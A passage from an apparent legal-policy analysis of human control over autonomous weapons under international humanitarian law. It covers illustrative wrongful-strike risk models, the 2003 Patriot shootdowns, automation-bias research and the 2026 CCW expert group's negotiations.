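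| Attack | Similar vehicles per hour | Hours active | Expected errors | Chance of a wrongful strike | With a supervisor who stops half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 11% | 6% |
| Valley, ten-minute search | 3 | 1/6 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Town | 20 | 6 | 2.4 | 91% | 70% |
| Town, 18-minute search | 20 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 11% | 6% |

In this model, a supervisor who stops half of the errors reduces the risk as much as halving the search time or the traffic would. That is far too little in the town, where the supervisor would have to stop 95% of the errors to bring the risk of a six-hour search down to the valley's 11%. Cutting the search to eighteen minutes would achieve the same reduction without a supervisor.

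This result depends considerably on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the munition never errs in clear weather but mistakes every similar vehicle for a target in fog, and that one day in fifty is foggy. Its average error rate is still one in fifty. But the chance of a wrongful strike in the town is only about 2% on a randomly chosen day, while a wrongful strike is almost certain on a foggy one. A commander can avoid nearly all of this risk by waiting for clear weather, but only if they know that fog causes the errors. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, since the same harvester may pass several times and be misidentified each time.

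The formula makes two other simplifications. It ignores the fact that a munition with a single warhead can't make a later mistake if it hits a genuine carrier first, and accounting for this would lower the figures. It also counts only vehicles mistaken for carriers, so it leaves out bystanders such as a family standing beside a genuine carrier, whose deaths might make a correctly aimed strike disproportionate.

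The law sets no such percentage. Whether a risk is acceptable would depend on the other weapons available and the purpose of the attack. But a commander who had reason to expect something like the 91% could hardly claim to have limited the weapon's effects as IHL requires.

### A ship's close-in defence

On the open sea, readings A, B and C lead to much the same conduct. Under reading A, the crew makes its judgement when it switches the gun on. The crew should know which civilian aircraft and boats are nearby, restrict the gun to fast objects approaching the ship, and keep it on only while an attack is likely. If no civilian traffic comes near the protected sector, *r* is close to zero and even a mediocre sensor poses little danger to civilians.

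Reading B adds the ability to switch the gun off when something changes, for example when a rescue helicopter takes off from a nearby vessel. An alarm or a radio call is enough to tell the crew about the helicopter. Reading C requires someone at the console for as long as the gun is on. That person may respond to the helicopter sooner, but can do no more than a crew under the other readings once a missile is three seconds away. Readings B and C therefore differ most during a long, quiet watch, when the crew could rely on an alarm under B but not under C.

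The same gun is a harder case in a harbour, where civil aircraft may cross the sector every few minutes and rounds that miss the missile may land in the town. Under any of the readings, the crew would have to make a new judgement rather than reuse the one it made at sea, and either narrow the gun's field of fire or keep the gun off until a threat appears.

### The munition in open country and in a town

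Launching into the valley while the road is open does not clearly satisfy reading A. On the invented numbers, the munition has about a one in nine chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The commander can foresee this, so the ICRC's strict version would probably forbid the launch. Cutting the search to ten minutes reduces the chance to 1%. Closing the road as well removes most of the remaining risk, provided the closure holds.

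Reading B allows somewhat more, because the patrol can report both a civilian vehicle and a family beside a genuine carrier. The difference depends on how well the patrol can see the road and how quickly it can report by radio. The commander still has to know the afternoon traffic, because reading B does not excuse a poor judgement at launch. Under reading C, an operator watches the camera feed, which might show a harvester that the patrol cannot see but miss a family hidden under trees. A careful commander might well want both the camera and the patrol, whichever reading the law adopts.

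In the town, reading A almost always rules out the attack. An eighteen-minute search there would have the same risk of mistaken identity as one in the valley, but every genuine carrier would probably have homes, shops or pedestrians beside it. The commander also cannot assess every street in advance.

Reading B helps less here than in the valley. Twenty similar vehicles pass each hour, one every three minutes on average, so a report that takes five minutes to arrive may be about a vehicle the munition has already hit. A single patrol also can't watch all the streets.

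On these numbers, the attack still would not meet the standard under Reading C. If an operator stops half of the errors, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in six hours is still about 70%. If the operator stopped nine errors in ten, the chance would be about 21%, not counting the risk to bystanders. The commander would do better to have a person approve each strike, though the munition would then no longer be autonomous, or to use a weapon against a single carrier that someone has already found.

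### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator flies an armed drone by radio and approves every strike, but enemy jamming cuts the link shortly before the drone reaches the carriers. If its software can then select and strike a target alone, the drone has become an autonomous weapon during the attack. The group's working description depends on what a system can do, so the drone may have fit that description from the start.

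Much depends on what the operator had done before the link failed. If they had chosen one carrier and looked at its surroundings, the drone that completes the dive resembles a fire-and-forget missile, because a person chose the target and made the judgement ten seconds earlier. If the operator had chosen nothing and the drone begins to search for a target on its own, it is like the munition in the valley, except that no one has made the assessment that should have come first.

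Under reading A, the drone may carry on after losing its link if the commander judged that possibility before launch. To do so, the commander must plan the flight as though the link will fail and consider what the drone could hit if it searched the area alone until its battery ran out. A commander who approved the flight only because an operator would approve each strike has not made that judgement, and the drone should stop.

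Under reading B, a drone that has lost contact must normally stop searching, because nobody can reconsider any longer. There is a fair argument that it may continue a dive at a chosen carrier, because on Norway's narrower interpretation there may be no new judgement to apply in the last few seconds. Under reading C, the drone must not strike at all after losing contact, because nobody can stop it.

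If drones had to disarm whenever they lost their link, an enemy could disarm every one of them with a jammer. This is a real military disadvantage, and it explains why armed forces want drones that can finish the mission alone. A commander can reduce it by judging two attacks before launch, one with the link working and one without it. While the link works, the drone may search a wide area as an operator watches. If the link fails, it may continue only for a few minutes and within a much smaller area, where the commander has already established that any strike would be lawful. Outside those limits, it disarms and comes down somewhere empty. Because a person has set both modes in advance, switching between them would seem consistent with the ban on a system changing its own mission, at least as Türkiye understands it.

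Norway's idea of renewed authorisation suggests a similar design. If a person must renew the drone's permission to strike every few minutes, a drone that loses its link will stop when its permission expires. A drone that needs an order to stop could keep striking because the order cannot reach it.

### Weapons aimed at people

Target profiles that describe people are difficult because almost every fact that determines a person's legal protection can change in seconds. A soldier who throws down a rifle and raises both hands is protected from that moment, as is one who collapses with a serious wound and stops fighting, but their outline and body heat hardly change. A profile based on rifles would include some hunters and guards, as well as a wounded man lying on his weapon.

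Reading A is therefore nearly impossible to satisfy, because the commander would have to know at activation that nobody in the area will surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian. Reading B requires news of a surrender to reach the commander, and the recall to reach the weapon, within the few seconds a surrender may take. Under reading C, an operator might see the raised hands in time if the picture is clear and the weapon pauses before it strikes. With a long enough pause, the weapon begins to resemble one that requires approval to strike.

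The ICRC proposes to ban any lethal autonomous weapon system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ban would cover use as well as design, so an army could not reprogram an anti-vehicle munition to target soldiers.

The ICRC's first reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It mentions the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon that keeps striking human shapes in a trench until none are moving comes close to denying quarter, even if nobody gave such an order.

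Armies may lawfully shell an enemy trench even though artillery cannot detect a surrender. But gunners choose a place and time at which they believe soldiers are fighting, and the shelling ends. The autonomous weapon would search for individuals, including a soldier crawling away with a broken leg. The ICRC's argument still rests on a judgement about what is realistic. The risk to civilians might be small, for example, if a sentry gun covered a fenced strip that only attackers would enter, although an attacker there could still be wounded or surrender.

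The ICRC's other reasons for a ban apply even if a disciplined army could use the sentry gun lawfully. It expects that these weapons, once developed, might spread to policing and other security work. Human rights law there generally permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that strikes whoever matches a profile would probably be incompatible with that. Based on experience with other weapons, the ICRC also thinks that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse them in ways that make violations worse, and that criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

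The ban would not cover the munition over the valley because its target profile describes a vehicle, even though the soldiers inside may also surrender. The ICRC would instead limit the use of weapons aimed at vehicles.

### Military objectives by nature

The most important of these limits would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC's reason is that other objects can lose their military role before the weapon strikes. A bus that has been carrying soldiers, for example, may have returned to purely civilian service. This is much less likely with a tank.

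The December draft would "restrict their use to military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of the same limit. The draft's wording is looser, since one could argue that a bus is a military object while soldiers are in it. The July 2026 draft omitted both this restriction and the ban on weapons aimed at people, and the ICRC asked the expert group to add them. In November the ICRC was still calling for a binding instrument that would prohibit systems that directly target humans and restrict other autonomous weapons, Anews reported.

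The ship's gun would meet the proposed limit, since an incoming missile is military by nature. So would the munition over the valley if the carriers are armoured. If the enemy moves its infantry in requisitioned farm lorries, the commander could not use an autonomous weapon against them, even when every lorry on the road is full of soldiers. A person would have to select each lorry as a target, or the commander would have to let them pass. Armed forces may find this hard to accept because it gives an enemy a reason to travel in civilian vehicles, but a commander is also most likely to kill civilians by mistake when an enemy travels that way.

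The limit does not protect people who live beside a tank or a radar. To protect them, the commander has to keep their street outside the search area.

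## How well people judge when they are called on during an attack

Each limit a commander sets before launch leaves people less to do afterwards, but under readings B and C they still have a task. Under reading B, a person who has been doing other work must understand what is happening over the valley in time to stop a wrongful strike. Under reading C, an operator must watch a screen for two hours and still notice when something goes wrong. Whether people can do either is more a question of psychology than of law, and some of the best evidence comes from an air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984.

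### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is the arrangement reading C assumes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

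On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending to its base, killing both airmen. The crew was looking out for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot sent out the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

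If the crew had waited a minute, they might have avoided the error. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves. Requiring a person to decide whether to fire, which is stricter than reading C, therefore did not prevent the error.

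After this, some units tried to allow for a second check before firing. They left the Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F-18.

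This case bears more directly on reading B. The director's control worked, and the arrangement was meant to guarantee a human decision, but in the rush he misjudged what his order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Investigators disagree about how much of this was human error. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that procurement officials' and contractors' choices about software were central to the risk of an accident in four cases, including the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory,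 blames over-reliance on automation, which he also traces to decisions by designers and trainers. He has some stake in that explanation because he warned the Army about the problem in 1992. The explanations are compatible, and under all of them a person at the controls was a weak safeguard against a fault that began elsewhere.

### Staying alert and catching up

The general who asked for a review of the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of job. Automation gives them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor. When the system has worked correctly for a long time, crews also become complacent and skip checks they would otherwise make. He calls it unrealistic to expect sustained high vigilance.

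The Tornado case is weak evidence for this claim, because the crew noticed the symbol, queried it and fired within about a minute, which inattentive people would not do. Hawley bases his view of vigilance more on research and on over 35 years of work with air-defence systems. His view is a reason to doubt that an operator can watch the valley well for two hours, but he gives no measured rate at which attention declines, so a commander cannot use it to decide whether to change operators after twenty minutes or ninety.

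Hawley's other concern is the minute of panic. Operators who have not been controlling a system take longer to notice that something is abnormal, work out what is happening and act. Over months they may also lose the skill, as pilots do when they rely too much on automated flight controls. In 2017 Hawley predicted that drivers of automated cars would also be unable to drop what they were doing and take over quickly and smoothly, though the prediction was based on aviation and air defence rather than measurements of drivers.

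The comparison with drivers is only partly useful. Calling off a strike takes less skill than taking over a car, because the operator may only have to stop the munition, while a driver has to steer. But working out whether to call it off may take longer, because an operator who depends on the munition's camera sees only what it shows, while a driver can look through the windscreen.

### Accepting the machine's answer

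Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten times whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each judgement. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

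People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds where they received a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate both their own understanding and the machine.

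These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often the machine misled them. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the survey group got 52%.

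In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public group.

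Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they treat this as distrust of algorithms, which is probably too strong. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design would have given them. The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

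Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cadets did better because of their military education. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI to begin with. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public group made almost no distinction between the two.

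The experiment was also easier than supervising a weapon. Participants formed their own view before they saw the machine's advice, whereas an operator over the valley may see the munition's choice first. Participants also had no long wait beforehand, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Most importantly, the experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act because no warning appears, which is the mistake an operator with a veto most needs to avoid. The cadets' 8% is probably closer to the best case than to what a commander should expect, and it does not support the assumption, used in the earlier formula for wrongful strikes, that a supervisor stops half of the errors.

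More reliable weapons may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such mistakes when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a better munition misidentifies one vehicle in 500 instead of one in 50, but its operator catches only one error in ten instead of one in two. The munition would still hit fewer civilian vehicles, about one in 556 instead of one in 100. But nearly all of the safety would come from the munition, and a commander would be wrong to count on the operator as a second safeguard.

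People can also go wrong by rejecting a machine's assessment. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress, according to Kahn and colleagues. *Machine Failing* counts the same event among its software cases. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to a preliminary inquiry reported in Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. Both events fit Heller's general case against human control, but the people involved had the power to fire, and an operator who can only stop a munition cannot fire at the wrong target.

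### How many weapons one person can follow

So far the operator has had one weapon to think about, but the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile shows how that can change. Nobody could alter the course of an early Tomahawk after launch. The later Tactical Tomahawk accepts new instructions in flight, so a person now has a job to do after launch.

In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their situational awareness and their scores on three measures of performance fell significantly. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The simulation results also suggested that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

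A commander should not conclude from the simulation that one person can supervise twelve munitions. The participants had to redirect missiles, which takes more work than stopping them, so someone who only had to stop them might be able to supervise more. But the participants did not have to look out for families on a road, and someone who did might be able to supervise far fewer.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one operator could control. Including the time each drone spends waiting for the operator lowered the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because operators lose track of the situation and have to catch up. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions.

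An example with invented numbers shows why the effect is so large. If each munition needs one minute of attention in every ten, one operator can look after ten. If the operator also spends two minutes each time catching up on what has happened since the last look, each munition takes three minutes in every ten, and the operator can look after only three. A person who moves among several munitions is in effect under reading B for all but one of them, even if ordered to supervise continuously.

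### The value of a kill switch

Human Rights Watch argues that a kill switch is only as useful as the time available to use it allows. A stop order works only if the total time needed to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and carry out the order is less than the time to impact.

Suppose a weapon will strike sixty seconds after an alert unless someone stops it. The Patriot crew had roughly that long, but the other numbers in this example are invented.

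| Step | Operator already watching | Operator called from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 s | 10 s |
| Understand the situation | 20 s | 45 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 10 s |
| Order takes effect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 38 s | 70 s |
| Time left before impact | 22 s | none (10 s too late) |

Both operators have the same switch, but only the first has enough time to use it. Either of them could stop the strike if given five minutes, but not in ten seconds.

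Understanding the situation takes the longest, but an operator can sometimes postpone it. If the commander's orders are to stop the munition at any alert and investigate afterwards, an operator called from other work needs only about fifteen seconds to respond. Stopping does little harm over the valley, because the munition can resume its search or come down in a field. A ship's crew cannot do the same with an incoming missile, because they may lose the ship if they stop the gun to think. Slow recovery of awareness is a more serious problem for defensive weapons than for offensive ones.

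The timeline also depends on an accurate alert. If a munition mistakes a harvester for a troop carrier, nothing triggers an alert, because its sensor readings match a normal target. In the Tornado case the display was wrong, so the crew would have had to discover that before they could understand anything else. Reading B requires a source of information that does not depend on the weapon's own sensors, such as the patrol near the road.

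In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 commentary in JURIST, the international law lecturer Elliot Winter describes proposals for a right to intervene that range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of this range because of the biases in AI systems. But an operator can have a working switch at all times and still have too little time to use it, for example when impact is two seconds away. A rule that guarantees sufficient time for deliberation may therefore prohibit more attacks than one that requires direct control at all times, even though it sounds weaker.

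Human Rights Watch would also reverse the usual order of reasoning, so that the level of human judgement and control determines whether a context is suitable. For the kill switch, a force would first work out how long the operator needs, then use the weapon only where the operator would have that much time. This test would be hard to meet on a busy road, but it is practical because the force can measure how long its operators take in exercises before it sends anyone to the valley.

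### Better screens, better training, fewer weapons

After 2003, the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe to the Patriot. It requires operators to explicitly consent to an engagement. The Army also changed the chain of command to provide more oversight of decisions to fire. With Weapon Safe, readying a launcher no longer caused it to fire, as had happened to the tactical director. But the feature made the Patriot less autonomous, and operators can still consent to a mistaken engagement, as the Tornado's loss suggests.

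Other design changes do not alter the weapon's autonomy. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a system that tracked operators' eye movements while they supervised simulated drones near hazard areas, and predicted when an operator was about to miss something. Alerts based on these predictions halved the damage to the drones. This is promising for reading C, but the system had been given the locations of the hazards, and no comparable system would have the information that a family is about to turn onto the road. Design can also make operators' judgement worse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

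The record on training is mixed. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews how to question the system's identifications and practised incidents like the shootdowns. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that an investigation found rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the US Navy shooting down one of its own jets. The West Point results suggest that better-prepared people do resist bad advice, but it is less certain that armed forces will keep people in the job long enough to become proficient.

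Giving each operator fewer weapons to supervise is the remedy with the clearest quantitative support, but armed forces are under pressure to give each operator more. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit in which twenty people using AI matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. That software supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon, but a force that now needs far fewer people for planning will probably want similar reductions in supervision.

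### What the evidence implies for each reading

Reading C requires sustained vigilance, which people are bad at, and a force can too easily satisfy it on paper. Hawley says that American air-defence units have long had to operate under "positive human control", and that in practice this has sometimes meant little more than having someone sit at the console. Watching still helps, because an operator who is paying attention starts the minute with a better understanding of the situation than one who was doing something else. But posting an operator for two hours provides much less protection than it appears to, unless that operator has few weapons to follow, takes regular breaks and gets alerts from an independent source.

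The main evidence against reading B is the time people need to understand the situation once they are called on. Reading B works where an independent report arrives minutes before a strike and the operator may stop the attack before investigating. It fails where the weapon acts within seconds of finding a target, even if the communications link is perfect. In that case, a commander should disregard the abort switch and launch only if the attack would satisfy reading A.

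The evidence also counts against Reading A. The people who programmed the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were not under the pressure of an attack, yet their criteria covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent, so the software had already contributed to the mistake before the Patriot crew saw the symbol.

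## Whether existing law already requires it

How well people judge during an attack affects the value of their judgement, but not whether the law requires it. Governments take four positions on whether existing law does. Their disagreement matters most for states that would stay out of a new treaty, because only existing law would bind them.

### One way to comply, or a condition of complying

The United States and Australia regard human control as one way of complying with IHL rather than a requirement of it. The text of Additional Protocol I supports this view, since it never mentions human control and its rules on attacks mostly let the attacker choose how to comply. One force might therefore comply by posting an operator and another by fitting a better sensor.

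The American delegation accepted that the rules require good-faith judgements, but not a specific determination that an attack will be lawful. Even on the American view, a commander who launched the munition over the valley without thinking about the road at all would probably have broken the law.

The United Kingdom agrees that no rule mentions control, but considers control essential for compliance. In September 2026, according to the UN transcript, its delegate based this view on Article 57, which requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and the military advantage they anticipate. Measures of control then put those judgements into effect. On this account, a commander needs the boundary and the timer because, without them, the commander's judgement about the valley would not affect what the munition did.

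Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force may need, and that looking at only one point in a weapon's life cycle would miss other controls, such as how a state governs its forces and their equipment. That is true, but the argument from Article 57 works only if somebody has also judged the particular attack.

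### Judgement that the rules presuppose

The ICRC holds that the rules on attacks already presuppose such a judgement. It told the expert group that control over a weapon's effects is part of existing law, not "a new rule or standard". The wording of Article 57 supports this. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" one that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They cannot comply without forming some expectation about that attack.

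A critic could reply that the 1977 drafters assumed human judgement only because they knew of no alternative, and that their assumption does not create an obligation. The assumption might become outdated if a machine could one day assess proportionality better than a commander.

The best answer is that the duties fall on people and "not on machines", as states provisionally agreed in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS rolling text. A commander who uses a machine's assessment therefore still has to decide whether it is good enough for this attack. This makes the ICRC's argument convincing about judgement at launch, but it is weaker on whether the commander must remain able to intervene, because that depends on the disputed reading of the duty to cancel an attack.

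Suppose the commander relies on a certificate that the munition rarely makes mistakes in farmland, and launches it without considering this valley. The ICRC would consider that a breach even if the munition destroyed a carrier with nobody nearby. The British reading of Article 57 seems to lead to the same result. On the American view, the commander might have complied if relying on the certificate was a good-faith judgement in the circumstances. These governments and the ICRC all accept that somebody has to make a judgement, but they disagree about how specific it must be.

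### The case for new law

Austria and Mexico are among the states that want a new treaty whatever the existing rules imply. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states need legal clarity and that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Because conclusions about the certificate differ, two allies could each follow their own lawyers and launch the same munition into the same valley, with only one having required its commander to study the road.

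Panama gave another reason, arguing that states need the concept of human control to establish who is responsible if an autonomous weapon violates IHL. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described a similar argument in an interview carried by ThePrint. He said supporters of new rules see accountability gaps in a body of law that places its obligations on states and individuals. A commander who launches a weapon carelessly is responsible for the result, so the gap in that case is smaller than it may seem. It is more serious if everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still did something nobody foresaw.

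Supporting a new treaty is consistent with believing that existing law already requires human control. The ICRC (2026) urges states to adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions, although it believes the present rules already require control over effects. Panama similarly described human control as part of a progressive development of IHL that clarifies existing norms. Opponents could later argue that a treaty requiring human judgement proves the earlier law did not require it. Drafters can guard against this by writing that the new provision restates an existing duty.

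At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, but saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

### What the expert group adopted

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It had used strong language in consensus reports before. In 2023 it concluded that states must ensure compliance with their international obligations throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The word "must" in that conclusion referred to duties that states already had.

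Delegates argued about such verbs because "shall" is the usual language of treaties, while "should" normally marks a recommendation. India asked for modal verbs that would not prejudge whether the elements would become a treaty. The December draft included a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair deleted it on 3 September. According to the UN transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", whereas "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and Chile were among those that regretted the deletion, and New Zealand thought the group could still have found wording for the main point.

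The best public guide to the verbs in the last version is a statement Türkiye made shortly before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate listed six paragraphs that used "must" and said there might be others. The following is based on comparing that list with the chair's account of the previous day's draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
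| Using weapons that cannot comply with IHL | "prohibited" | Prohibitions kept, at least some apparently with "must" |
| Making or transferring such weapons | "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Human judgement and control | "is needed" | Reworded as "control and human judgement", which the chair called a requirement |
| Practical measures of control | "should ensure" | Not among the "must" paragraphs that Türkiye listed |
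| Legal reviews of weapons | "should" | "must", which Türkiye reads as limited to each state's own obligations |
| Preventing violations and investigating incidents | "must" | Probably still "must" |

The list does not show whether the most important verb, the "must" in paragraph 34, applies to human judgement or only to compliance with the law. In the draft of 3 September, paragraph 34 concerned using the weapons in accordance with international law, and paragraph 35 concerned control and human judgement. By the next evening the paragraphs on practical measures and legal reviews had both moved up by one, so the group had dropped or merged a paragraph somewhere before them. The answer depends on where it did so. The chair's word "requirement" suggests that the "must" applies to human judgement, but the transcripts come from speech recognition, and the UN warns that they are not official records.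 The published report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the source for the exact verb.

### How the sentence on judgement changed

Besides reversing the order of judgement and control, delegates changed the central sentence of the December draft in two ways.

The draft that governments debated in September moved context into a separate paragraph. One paragraph dealt with control and human judgement, and the next with the circumstances that affect them. Canada wanted the text to say that context "should be considered", because people need to know the circumstances to decide which measures an attack requires. The separation makes the text easier to follow, but if judgement is a requirement and context is only something to consider, a government could claim that a general judgement about a type of weapon is enough. Bangladesh had warned against this and asked for a determination based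 on the circumstances of the attack, not just "a general legal assessment".

Delegates also changed the December text's reference to "international law, in particular IHL". Israel wanted to mention only applicable IHL because it feared that a wider phrase would bring in obligations from other bodies of law. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the wider phrase because human rights law and other rules may also apply in an armed conflict. The United States proposed an alternative that the United Kingdom and Canada supported, and the chair aligned the text with the preamble of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He later summarised the result as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Both sides can accept this phrase because it does not specify whether human rights law is included. Including it would make little difference to the commander in the valley, since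 the rules on attacks would govern the launch anyway. It could matter more for an occupying army that uses an autonomous weapon at a checkpoint.

It is hard to establish who obtained which wording at the end of the negotiations. The chair moved the paragraphs on control into an informal session on the evening of 3 September, and the group finished the text late the following night. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

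### The legal weight of the report

The report is not a treaty, as France and Portugal both said during the final week. Portugal added that delegates were neither codifying nor developing international law. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Where the report says a state "must" do something, the state is therefore bound only if some other rule already imposes that duty.

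The expert group's report could still influence how lawyers read existing treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must take into account later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. The report is unlikely to qualify, because the states that adopted it are not the same as those party to Additional Protocol I, and they did not claim to be interpreting that Protocol. It is better seen as evidence of what governments were prepared to accept. A government that joined the consensus could not easily argue later that nobody needs to exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon.

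Türkiye tried to limit even this effect. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter or expand existing ones. It said that the "must" paragraphs reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. It added that joining the consensus did not mean it acknowledged the paragraphs as settled customary law. This protects its position as a state outside Additional Protocol I. Customary law binds states even if they have not joined a treaty, so acknowledging the paragraphs as custom would have removed much of the benefit of staying out of the Protocol.

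Türkiye rejected any requirement of constant direct human control and said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The chair promised to record the statement and asked whether anyone else wished to speak, and nobody did. This silence should not count as agreement, because Türkiye was explaining its own position and the group was hurrying to finish the report.

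The ICRC can accept both of these points and still maintain that a commander who has not assessed the valley breaks existing law. Türkiye's understanding counts against treating the report as a source of a requirement for continuous supervision (reading C), but it does not show that anything less than situational judgement would satisfy existing IHL.

### Two more years

Support for turning the elements into a treaty had grown before the review conference of November 2026. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution that the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote was politically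 significant but created no obligation, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

The conference began with a more ambitious proposal than the one it accepted. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had drafted a mandate for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries wanted to go faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027.

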